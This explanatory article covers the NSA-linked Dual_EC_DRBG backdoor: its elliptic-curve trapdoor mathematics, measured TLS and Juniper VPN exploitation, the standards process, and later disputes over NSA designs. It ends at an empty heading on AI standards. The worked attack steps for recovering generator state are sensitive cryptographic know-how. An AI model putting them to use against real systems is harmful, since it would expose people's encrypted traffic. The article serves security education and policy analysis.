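# The NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor and trust in government-shaped AI standards

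## How does Dual_EC_DRBG work, and what can the holder of its secret number do?

Dual_EC_DRBG, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual EC for short), is an algorithm that produces random-looking numbers for encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, included it in a 2006 cryptographic standard and withdrew it in 2014. The algorithm and its constants came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that makes the output predictable, and documents leaked in 2013 by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had planned this. Some people now cite the case to argue against giving security agencies a part in artificial intelligence (AI) standards, and others cite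 it as a precedent for AI models with backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, built deliberately, that work for whoever holds the secret.

### Random numbers and internal state

Encryption protects a message only as long as nobody can guess the key, and a computer gets its keys from a random number generator. True randomness, gathered from unpredictable physical events, is scarce, so software uses an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch a short secret input into many numbers. Some of these numbers stay secret and serve as keys. Others are nonces, which a program uses once and often sends unencrypted. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015) that the visible numbers must therefore not help an eavesdropper predict the secret ones.

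The generator keeps a secret internal state between outputs. Each step computes an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Both steps are deterministic, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output until the software mixes in fresh randomness. A safe generator therefore needs an output step that nobody can reverse to recover the state.

Dual EC uses elliptic curves for its one-way steps. An elliptic curve here is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Adding two points means drawing the line through them, finding the third place where it meets the curve, and flipping the sign of that point's y. (An extra "point at infinity" acts as zero.) Multiplying a point Q by a whole number s means adding up s copies of Q. This is quick even when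 s is enormous, because a computer can double repeatedly, from Q to 2Q to 4Q, and add the multiples it needs. Finding s from Q and sQ is the discrete logarithm problem. No publicly known method solves it in practice on P-256, the curve that matters most here, which has roughly 2²⁵⁶ points.

The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. Here x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point. A generator in state s outputs x(sQ) with the top 16 of its 256 bits removed, then moves to the next state, x(sP). An outsider who sees the output cannot recover s, and without s there seems to be no way to compute the next state.

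### The attack

In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson gave a short talk at the Crypto conference, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, which showed how to get around this without finding s. The number of points on the curve is prime, so every point on it, including P, is a multiple of Q. This means that P = dQ for some number d. An attacker who knows d and can recover the point R = sQ from an output can multiply R by d to get dR = dsQ = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state.

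To recover R, the attacker has to guess the 16 bits missing from the output, which can be filled in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways. About half of the resulting numbers are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. Each of the others belongs to two points that differ only in the sign of y, and both lead to the same state, so the attacker needs to try only one. That leaves about 32,000 candidate states, and the attacker can find the right one by checking them against the next few bits of output. In Shumow and Ferguson's experiments, 32 bytes of output (one 30-byte block and two bytes of the next) were enough to identify the state every time.

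The same attack can be worked by hand on a small curve if the generator drops no bits. The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 has 19 points, counting the point at infinity. In this example, Q = (5, 1), and the designer secretly picks d = 7, so P = 7Q = (0, 6). A user's generator in state 5 computes 5Q = (9, 16) and outputs 9. The attacker puts x = 9 into the equation and gets y² = 1, so the point is either (9, 16) or (9, 1). Multiplying (9, 16) by 7 gives (10, 11), so the next state is 10. The user's generator reaches the same state by computing 5P = (10, 11). Its next output will be x(10Q) = 7, which the attacker can compute in advance. The attacker could also have used (9, 1), because multiplying it by 7 gives (10, 6), which has the same x-coordinate and therefore gives the same state.

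Anyone could find d = 7 here by trying the multiples of Q in turn. On P-256 that is hopeless, and the backdoor depends on the difference. A designer who picks d first and computes one point from the other knows d. Everybody else, even with the full specification in hand, faces the discrete logarithm problem. (Cryptographers call a backdoor of this type kleptographic.)

But d exists for every such pair of points, however the points were chosen, so its existence is not evidence of anyone's intentions. The back door works only for someone who knows d, and the standard did not state how Q was generated. Shumow and Ferguson said explicitly that they were not claiming "NIST intentionally put a back door in this PRNG", and they demonstrated the attack with a Q they had generated themselves. They also suggested dropping far more bits from each output or generating a random Q for each instance of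 the generator. Either change would have prevented the attack.

### What the attack costs against web encryption

The talk assumed that the attacker sees a full block of output, but real software may expose less. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, measured how much this matters in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Because nobody has published the d for the standard points, the team made a new Q with a known d and wrote it into the C and Java versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL. Dual EC was the default generator in BSAFE. The team then recorded connections and attacked them with a cluster of 16 processors.

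At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends 28 random bytes unencrypted, along with a session identifier that often comes from the same generator. It also uses the generator to produce a private key for the key exchange. The attacker recovers the generator's state from the public values, runs the generator forward to find the private key, and checks the result against the server's public key. The attacker can then compute the session keys. The attack works on recorded traffic, even long after the connection has closed.

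| Library and situation | Output the attacker sees | What the attacker must guess | Worst case, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE-C | 60 bytes, always including a full block | 16 bits, at up to 30 starting positions | 0.04 |
| BSAFE-Java | 28 bytes | 32 bits | 63.96 |
| SChannel, with an earlier connection | 28 bytes | 32 bits | 62.97 |
| SChannel, one connection only | 32 bytes, partly altered | about 34 bits | 182.64 |
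| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 32 bytes | 16 bits, then about 20 bits of clock time | 0.02 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, process number unknown | 32 bytes | 16 bits, then about 35 bits of extra input | 83.32, doubling with each unknown bit of the counter |

Most of the spread comes from small programming choices that nobody had previously connected with Dual EC. BSAFE-C saves leftover bytes from one request for the next, so the session identifier and the 28 random bytes form one long stretch. BSAFE-Java does not draw its session identifier from the generator, so the attacker has only 28 bytes, two short of a block. The two missing bytes multiply the work by 65,536. SChannel scrambles part of the session identifier before sending it. It also draws the secret number before the 28 random bytes, so an attacker using those bytes must get them from an earlier connection.

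OpenSSL exposes a lot of output, but at every request it mixes the time, a counter and the running process's ID number into the state. How long the attack takes depends on how much of this extra input the attacker can guess. The OpenSSL figures are somewhat hypothetical because, in the library as shipped, a bug shut the generator down as soon as anyone switched Dual EC on. The module had still passed FIPS validation, the certification that a product needs for sale to the US government. Perhaps nobody ever ran Dual EC in OpenSSL, but the researchers fixed the bug because some vendor might quietly have done the same.

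The holder of d could easily attack a single target. Except for OpenSSL, Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for one attack would cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. If a server signs its messages with DSA or ECDSA, two common algorithms, breaking one connection also reveals its long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate the server. On a website about the study, Checkoway and colleagues wrote that mass surveillance was probably possible against BSAFE-C, but that for the other libraries it would depend on the attacker's computing power and the amount of traffic. These findings are not evidence that anyone carried out such attacks. An internet scan in the April 2014 version of the study found the marking that identifies BSAFE-Java on only 386 of 8 million servers, but BSAFE-C leaves no such marking, so the number of exposed servers could have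 been much higher.

### Two changes that helped an attacker

In the June 2006 version of the standard, extra input could stop the attack, not just slow it down. A March 2007 revision removed that protection.

In the 2006 version, each new request begins by computing s ⊕ H, which flips the bits of the state s wherever H, a hash of the extra input, has a 1. After an output x(sQ), the next state is therefore x((s ⊕ H)P) instead of x(sP). The attacker can still multiply by d to get sP. But even an attacker who knows the extra input has no known way to get from sP to (s ⊕ H)P, because flipping bits in s does not correspond to any simple operation on the point.

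The 2007 version adds one more state update at the end of every request. The state therefore becomes s′ = x(sP), the value the basic attack recovers, before the generator mixes in any extra input. The attacker can compute s′, guess the extra input, and continue from s′ ⊕ H for each guess. Extra input prevents this only if the attacker cannot guess it.

The revision made no practical difference for the libraries that Checkoway and colleagues attacked. BSAFE and SChannel used no extra input, and SChannel in effect ran the 2006 version, apparently because of a programming error. OpenSSL drew 32 bytes at once for its session identifier. In the 2006 version, extra input obstructs the attack only when a request yields 30 bytes or fewer, because a longer request exposes consecutive blocks with no extra input between them. The revision did make the attack possible against software that used guessable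 extra input and drew 30 bytes or fewer at a time.

The official purpose of the additional update was "backtracking resistance", meaning that anyone who stole the current state should not be able to reconstruct the number the generator had just delivered. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have done this. The generator could have delivered its output, then absorbed the extra input, then updated the state. That order is faster and would have left the obstacle in place. This is a fair argument that the revision was a poor design, but it doesn't establish why anyone chose it. Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem*, a page on a website where several of these researchers collected their work on Dual EC, leaves the question of intent open.

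Extended Random raises the same doubt. A 2008 draft by Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed this addition to TLS, which let a client ask for longer public nonces. With it, the attacker no longer has to guess the two missing bytes, and the work falls from about 2³¹ steps to 2¹⁵. It would also have exposed the versions of Dual EC on two larger curves, whose blocks are too long to attack with only 28 visible bytes. The Department of Defense requested and funded the draft because it held that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level. Bernstein and colleagues find no merit in this, since 28 random bytes already make an accidental repeat practically impossible. Project Bullrun's *Extended Random* (2014) offers two explanations, an honest mistake about security or a wish to make Dual EC easier to exploit, without choosing between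 them.

The Extended Random draft never became a standard. Checkoway and colleagues found disabled code for it in BSAFE-Java, but had no evidence that RSA Security had ever shipped a version with it enabled. In an earlier survey of TLS traffic, however, clients had requested Extended Random in about one of every 77,000 connections.

### The break-in at Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen firewalls, which also ran virtual private networks (VPNs) that encrypt traffic between an organisation's sites. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, using the standard P but a Q of its own. On 17 December 2015 it announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. Outside researchers compared the affected versions with the patched ones and found that the decryption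 flaw came from a small change. Somebody had replaced Juniper's Q and the values that the software uses to test itself.

After the Snowden leaks, Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS passed all Dual EC output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw numbers that the attack needs. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) that the second generator never ran. The routine that prepared it set a shared counter to 32, the value at which the second generator's loop stopped, so the loop was skipped and ScreenOS returned the raw Dual EC output still in memory.

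Other changes in the same 2008 release helped an attacker. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the team's later account, Juniper lengthened the nonces in its VPN key exchange from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs at least 26 bytes of a block, so it would have failed against the old nonces. ScreenOS also began to generate nonces in advance, usually before the secret keys, so an eavesdropper could often break a connection using only its own traffic. The researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted all three kinds of VPN connection they tried. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, which Juniper has never explained.

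Dual EC was slow and already under suspicion when Juniper used it. According to SecurityWeek, Juniper told members of Congress that a customer had asked for the algorithm, but did not name the customer. Bloomberg, in *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), identified it as the Department of Defense, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. Bloomberg also attributed the 2012 change of Q to APT 5, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's inquiry and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling", and the Pentagon declined to discuss its dealings with Juniper. The attribution to APT 5 is plausible and fits Juniper's reference to a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", but it rests on anonymous sources and a document that the public has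 not seen.

Reuters reported in 2020 that Juniper had told Congress that an unnamed national government had converted the mechanism first created by the NSA. The intruders took over a design in which the ability to read traffic depends on one constant, Q. ScreenOS already contained that design and already leaked enough raw output, so they only had to replace Juniper's Q. They did not steal the NSA's secret number, d, which works only with the standard Q and would have been useless with Juniper's. A firewall with an ordinary generator would have required much larger changes, which somebody would have been more likely to notice. The altered firewalls' random numbers looked no different from before, and the change stayed in official releases for more than three years.

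The incident is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems for the claim that governments cannot keep such secrets, since no secret is known to have leaked. It is strong evidence for a different danger, that somebody else can replace Q with a point whose secret number they know. Juniper has not disclosed how it generated its original Q, so it is unknown whether anyone ever held the secret number for that point. Its first patch, in December 2015, restored the original Q, which shut the intruders out but left the firewalls open to anyone who might have known the original number. Juniper removed Dual EC from ScreenOS only in 2016.

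## How did the NSA's generator become a standard, and how was it withdrawn?

When Juniper added Dual EC to its firewalls in 2008, three standards bodies had already approved the algorithm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2005 and NIST in 2006. X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry, followed in 2007. All three versions were based on X9's drafts, and by the end most of the people working on those drafts were NIST and NSA employees.

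### From X9 to ISO

X9, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits, began work on random number generators in 1998 and made little progress for five years. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who joined the project in 2003, recalled in a December 2013 talk, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that the work became "mainly a US government effort". The NSA contributed Dual EC and one other generator. According to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review from NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), NIST's staff concentrated on two designs of their own, and nobody at NIST specialised in elliptic curves. In an internal draft that NIST has since released, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside the case for Dual EC and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could look over the section on generators of this type.

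ISO was meanwhile writing its own standard, without Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved ISO's draft, and most of the 150 or so comments asked for small corrections. The United States objected to the whole document, calling it too shallow, and offered a 153-page replacement, an early version of the X9 text. The replacement contained Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later published. The Americans acknowledged that the text needed more work and that X9 had not yet approved it. Two years later ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

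The vote, the objection and the attachment are on record, but the NSA's part in them is an inference. The New York Times reported in 2013 that the NSA had pushed its standard on the international group and had privately called the effort "a challenge in finesse". Bernstein and colleagues presume that the phrase refers to this episode. Their reading is reasonable, though the objection came from the US national body.

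### Where Q came from

NIST held a public workshop on random number generation in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC and argued that its "increased assurance" justified its slowness. As far as Bernstein and colleagues could find, no document published at the time identified the NSA as the designer. NIST's eventual standard, Special Publication 800-90, listed Kelsey and a NIST colleague, Elaine Barker, as its authors.

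On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered that P was the curve's usual starting point and that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". Anyone with that private key can easily compute d, the secret number needed to use the backdoor. Johnson added that the designers could have produced Q as they would another standard starting point, making it much harder for them to know d. But, Johnson wrote, "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it".

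This email is probably the most damaging document from the period. It is one participant's account of what the NSA wanted, and it does not explain the NSA's decision or show that anybody kept the private key. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for forbidding Johnson to discuss a safer way of choosing a public constant. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had missed the email's significance at the time.

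On 21 January 2005 Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, filed a provisional US patent application naming Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone as inventors. The application described the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG that Shumow and Ferguson would present in 2007. Certicom proposed using the attack to give "trusted law enforcement agents" access to encrypted messages, including TLS traffic. It also described how to prevent the attack by hashing an arbitrary string to derive the generator's points, so that anyone could check them.

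*Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow*, a page on the Project Bullrun website, shows that the US patent office referred the application to the Department of Defense in spring 2005 so that officials could decide whether to keep it secret. An NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy on 2 February 2006. The NSA therefore had a written description of the attack at least four months before NIST published its standard, though the generator's designers may have known about it earlier. The recommendation doesn't show whether the NSA had something to hide, because an agency that did might also have let the application through to avoid drawing attention to it. The application became public in July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed until December 2013. Brown later described the patent as a way of making the possibility known "at first quietly".

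### The points that NIST required

According to Kelsey, Ferguson reported the same attack to the X9 group in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices that already used them to be eligible for FIPS validation. It added that other users could reasonably generate their own points. Kelsey recalled in the 2013 talk that the problem "didn't seem like a real threat". The obvious remedy was to choose new points by a procedure anyone could verify, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the original points. NIST staff later told the VCAT reviewers that the Department of Defense was using them too.

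X9 and NIST settled for an appendix on how to generate other points, but NIST then discouraged people from using it. *The basic back door*, another Project Bullrun page, quotes NIST's advice to use the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points". It also quotes a separate clause that required a NIST-approved curve "with associated points" wherever a product needed FIPS certification. A company that generated its own safe points therefore could not get them validated for sale to the US government. Kelsey knew of nobody who had ever used the option.

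The FIPS clause was already in X9's draft of June 2004, before the earliest known description of the attack, so it can't have been a response to the warnings. But NIST kept the clause after hearing them. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven who took part in the VCAT review, thought the appeal to existing products was very weak. Two devices can communicate even if they use different random number generators, so NIST could have approved new points without breaking existing products.

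### The bias

NIST released a draft of its standard in December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. In March, Kristian Gjøsteen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology sent in a paper showing that Dual EC's output was slightly biased. The bias arises because some numbers are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve, and dropping 16 bits does not fully even out the gaps they leave. Gjøsteen called the practical impact modest but thought the flaw unacceptable in a generator whose appeal was its mathematical foundation. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven University of Technology improved the attack and concluded that Dual EC was insecure.

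The simplest fix was to drop many more bits from each output, which would also have closed the backdoor. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and another VCAT reviewer, reports that the NSA told NIST the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this. Felten adds that the backdoor "might be a reason" for the NSA's position. This is a suspicion about motive, but the NSA's advice did leave the backdoor usable.

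NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias intact and an optional workaround in an appendix. Both papers had arrived after the deadline for comments, but NIST acted on two other late comments, one received on 3 February and one from Johnson received on 31 March, so lateness doesn't explain why it set the papers aside.

### The 2007 warning and the RSA contract

Shumow and Ferguson's talk made the attack widely known among cryptographers in August 2007. That November, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) told Wired readers not to use Dual EC "under any circumstances". He was also puzzled about why anyone would choose it, since it seemed too obvious as a trap and was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

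NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and that it would not withdraw the algorithm. Preneel calls this answer evasive, since NIST could have investigated who generated P and Q and made the findings public. Kelsey had asked Johnson about Q three years earlier. NIST staff later admitted to the reviewers that they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have a backdoor, rather than whether they believed it had one.

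More than 50 cryptographic modules with FIPS validation came to include Dual EC, although most cryptographers assumed after 2007 that it had been abandoned. It was also the default generator in RSA Security's BSAFE library. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the "preferred, or default" method in BSAFE. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator or had ever signed a contract intended to weaken its products, but it did not publish the terms of its dealings with the NSA. The denial concerns RSA's knowledge and intentions, so it does not rule out a payment. Schneier had asked why anybody would choose such a slow generator, and the deal would explain RSA's choice if Reuters was right.

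### The Snowden documents

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian published stories based on documents from Edward Snowden. The documents concerned BULLRUN, the NSA's code name for its work on defeating encryption, and the SIGINT Enabling Project (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications). According to the published pages, the project aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies".

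These pages do not name Dual EC. The first Times story did not name it either (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*), but it clearly referred to the algorithm, describing a weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007 in a standard NIST adopted in 2006. The Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered this weakness, and it named Dual EC a few days later.

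Published documents therefore show that the NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The claim that Dual EC came from that programme depends on journalists' reading of memos they did not publish. The Johnson email and the NSA's advice on the bias make that reading much more credible, because they fit it closely and are independent of the leak.

### The NSA's explanations

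Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, said in a conference talk in May 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. He had also told the people writing the standard that other users could put in any parameters they liked. In an interview for Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography 'back door', say scientists*, he denied that the NSA had ever tried to put a backdoor in a NIST algorithm. He said that P and Q were random and came from the system that generates cryptographic values for the US government. He accepted that some number relates the two points, but said that the agency does not know it.

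George's account of the points is possible. A machine could have produced a random private key, computed Q from it and discarded the key, which would be consistent with Johnson's email. But George was repeating what colleagues had said about how the points were made, and the NSA has offered no proof. The claim that the NSA expected no other users is harder to accept, given the American campaign at ISO and, if Reuters was right, a payment to make Dual EC the default in a commercial library. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on that payment, the FIPS clause or the instruction to Johnson.

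Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, came closest to an apology in a 2015 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He wrote that the NSA should have stopped supporting Dual EC as soon as researchers found the potential for a trapdoor, and called its failure to do so regrettable. He did not say that the NSA had built a backdoor or that it held d.

### Withdrawal and review

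Soon after the stories appeared, NIST issued a bulletin strongly recommending against Dual EC and reopened the standard for public comment, both by 10 September 2013. In April 2014 it announced that it was removing the algorithm and asked users to switch to one of the three other generators in the standard. NIST was still revising the document in early 2015.

NIST's director also asked the VCAT, a standing panel of outside advisers, to examine how the agency makes cryptographic standards. The VCAT recruited seven experts, who had to report individually because federal rules on advisory committees barred them from issuing a joint finding. They had only a few weeks, and most of the internal emails were still awaiting clearance for release. The NSA was vetting its own correspondence with NIST, and nobody from the NSA came to the main meeting.

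Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a backdoor. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith, but wrote that it "failed to exercise independent judgment but instead deferred extensively to NSA". Ron Rivest of MIT, one of the inventors of the RSA algorithm, wrote that the standard "almost certainly" contained a backdoor. Preneel found NIST negligent and said the evidence was insufficient to decide whether it had been complicit. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw plenty of procedural failings but "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by either agency to undermine the algorithm.

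The other three reports dealt mainly with remedies. Vint Cerf of Google thought NIST's staff were probably too hard on themselves, but insisted that the NSA must have no veto over their work. Ellen Richey of Visa recommended treating the NSA as a participant with a conflict of interest, because it helps to write security standards and also intercepts communications. Fran Schrotter of ANSI asked for written procedures, neutral oversight and an appeals process.

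Cerf's concern about a veto had some basis. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA. Under the agencies' 1989 agreement, either could refer a disputed security technique up to cabinet level, and neither could act on it until the dispute was settled. The agreement was in force throughout Dual EC's development and was replaced only in 2010. Felten thought it might have worked as a veto, but none of the reviewers reported that the NSA had invoked it over Dual EC. The VCAT concluded that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able to assess and reject it.

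### Would the new rules have caught Dual EC?

NIST set out its reforms in an internal report, NISTIR 7977. It released drafts in February 2014 and January 2015 and announced the final version in March 2016 (NIST, 2016). The report commits NIST to maintaining strong expertise of its own and working with outside researchers, and NIST is to review it at least every five years. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) lists the changes to its working practices that NIST was planning alongside the second draft. The table compares these changes with the failures in this case.

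| Change | What went wrong with Dual EC | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Name every NSA co-author and contribution | The 2006 standard listed only NIST authors | Yes, in part. Readers would have known who supplied P and Q |
| Require public review and analysis of NSA designs | X9's drafts were hard for outsiders to get | Probably. More cryptographers would have looked for the attack before publication |
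| Publish all comments and answer each one | NIST's published comments omit both papers on the bias | Yes. NIST would have had to defend the bias openly |
| Accept comments at any time | The bias papers came after the deadline, and the public warning came after publication | Yes, if NIST had then acted on them |
| Keep drafts, notes and internal analyses | People raised concerns repeatedly, and nobody tracked them | A little. Kelsey already had Johnson's email in 2004 |
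| Hire more cryptographers | NIST relied on the NSA for elliptic curves | Probably the most. Staff could have rejected the NSA's assurances on technical grounds |

None of the listed changes would have affected the American objection at ISO or a private contract with RSA. Most of them make a warning easier to see without requiring anyone to heed it, but NIST had already heard about both the bias and the backdoor before it published. One of Felten's recommendations would have dealt with Dual EC directly. Felten wanted NIST to aim for standards that resist backdoors by design and, where it cannot rule one out, to say so and explain how to reduce the risk. Under that rule, the NSA's assurances about P and Q would not have mattered.

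Kelsey did not expect the new procedures alone to prevent another Dual EC, saying "mostly they're not enough". Kelsey thought independent expertise, a different culture at NIST and a very different relationship with the NSA mattered more. Kelsey also observed that standards bodies were used to members manoeuvring to get their own patents into a standard, but much less used to members who might be trying to weaken one.

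## Does the case count against government roles in AI standards?

In October 2014, the United States proposed two more NSA designs to ISO, whose experts then had to evaluate work from a suspected saboteur. The designs, Simon and Speck, are block ciphers, which scramble data in fixed-size blocks under a secret key, and were meant for cheap devices with little computing power. Neither contains anything like Dual EC's Q, but delegates worried that the NSA might know an attack that outsiders had not found. In *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (2017), Schneier quoted a Reuters report that traced their distrust largely to the Snowden documents.

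A block cipher repeats a simple operation, called a round, many times. Its security margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack cannot get through. The NSA's designers did not explain their security reasoning until 2017, when they wrote that every version kept a margin above 25%. ISO experts calculated from the designers' own figures that no version of Speck had a margin above about 18%. The NSA's representatives replied that the experts had misread the text, and declined to explain further. They also would not say whether the agency knew of attacks beyond the published ones, although the NSA has attested in writing that it knows of no technique for exploiting Simon or Speck.

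In the first formal ballot, in early 2017, 15 countries approved the ciphers, 8 opposed them and 26 abstained, so the proposal fell just short of the two-thirds it needed. After two more ballots, the countries at an April 2018 meeting voted eight to four to cancel the project. The committee said the decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security, and Schneier doubted in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018) that they had backdoors. Kostyuk and Landau attributed the rejection to the NSA's refusal to explain its design. The NSA's failure to give the reasons delegates asked for was enough for them to reject the ciphers without proof of sabotage.

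But seven months later, a different ISO committee published both ciphers in standards for radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. ISO/IEC, the joint publisher, confirmed the Simon standard in 2024.

### The post-quantum dispute

Daniel J. Bernstein, who co-wrote *Dual EC*, now alleges that the NSA is influencing newer cryptographic standards too. NIST has standardised algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, including ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a key. Software usually runs these algorithms alongside an older elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, is considering a document on using ML-KEM alone in TLS. Bernstein called the document "NSA-driven" on his blog, cr.yp.to (2025), and compared it to a standard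 for cars without seatbelts. According to Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, he also accused the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, of trying to steer NIST towards this weaker arrangement.

The technical case for pairing post-quantum encryption with an elliptic-curve layer is strong. Researchers completely broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum process, in 2022, but an elliptic-curve layer would have kept its users safe from anyone without a quantum computer. Bernstein took his objections to the Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals within the IETF, in April 2026 (Bernstein, 2026, *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*). The working group asked for final objections in February and again in July. According to *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a message sent to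 a cryptography mailing list, a chair had to approve Bernstein's posts during the July round, which could delay them by up to two working days.

The same message lists the arguments on the other side. Several widely used libraries already support ML-KEM alone, and government suppliers want a document to cite because the NSA's list of approved algorithms calls for it. Viktor Dukhovni (2026), in a reply under the same title, pointed out that the draft is informational, is marked "not recommended", and only tells people who have already chosen this option how to use it consistently. Bernstein's answer is the title of one of his posts, *RFCs on weakened crypto are not fixed by warnings*. Another participant complained that Bernstein had avoided NIST's technical seminars, which were still open to him, in favour of a more political forum.

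NIST does not appear to have answered the complaint directly. After Anthropic published new research on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM, NIST said on 3 December 2026 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that outside cryptographers found the research interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use.

Bernstein's engineering argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it is more convincing than the charge of sabotage. The dispute is about dropping a visible safeguard, and nobody has identified a secret number that would let the NSA break ML-KEM. Still, calling something optional is less reassuring than it sounds, since Dual EC was also optional and spread partly because government purchasing rules favoured it.

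### Why NIST kept its position

In 2022, before the current dispute, Kostyuk and Landau called Bernstein "largely an outlier" in his distrust of NIST. Participation in NIST's post-quantum project supports their view, with 82 submissions from residents of 25 countries. They credit the continued trust in NIST to its quick withdrawal of Dual EC, its greater openness and its larger staff, which grew from four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC to more than 12 by 2019. NIST also had goodwill from the open competition that produced AES, the standard cipher for most data. Two Belgians designed the winner, and the NSA did not enter.

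There was also nobody to take over from NIST. Cryptographers distrusted standards from the Chinese and Russian governments. Germany, France and the United Kingdom opposed a joint European effort, and companies could neither issue a US federal standard nor easily pass as neutral judges. One cryptographer told Kostyuk and Landau that an algorithm NIST chooses is "used all over the world". The remark is partly evidence of NIST's power, since even people who distrust NIST have a reason to take part when its choice determines what everyone uses. But participants also attack each other's designs in public, and Dual EC got very little such scrutiny before NIST approved it.

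### The curves that were probably innocent

After 2013 some cryptographers also began to suspect P-256 and the other curves that NIST had recommended since the late 1990s. Each curve has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where a hash function generated b from a seed, a number that the NSA supplied without explanation. The hash stops a designer from choosing b directly, but a designer who secretly knew how to break a certain class of curves could have tried seeds until one produced a curve in that class.

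When Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds in 2014, Solinas said they came from hashing a humorous English message, but he could no longer remember the message or the exact procedure (Cook 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In 2023 the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the message.

Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026, after one of its Claude models traced the seeds for NIST's curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda verified the result. Someone could still have tried many starting times, but they would have had far fewer seeds to choose from than if they could pick any seed, so a deliberate search for a weak curve now looks much less likely. Valsorda then recommended NIST's curves over Bernstein's Curve25519.

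The suspicion about the curves was reasonable but probably mistaken. Kostyuk and Landau had already noted that nobody had found a weakness in the curves and that the curves came from the NSA's defensive branch. But the NSA had given the public no way to check the seeds, and by 2014 the person who knew how the seeds were made had forgotten. If the NSA had published the procedure with the seeds, much of the doubt would not have arisen. According to Cook, that doubt held back adoption of the curves.

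### The argument about AI standards

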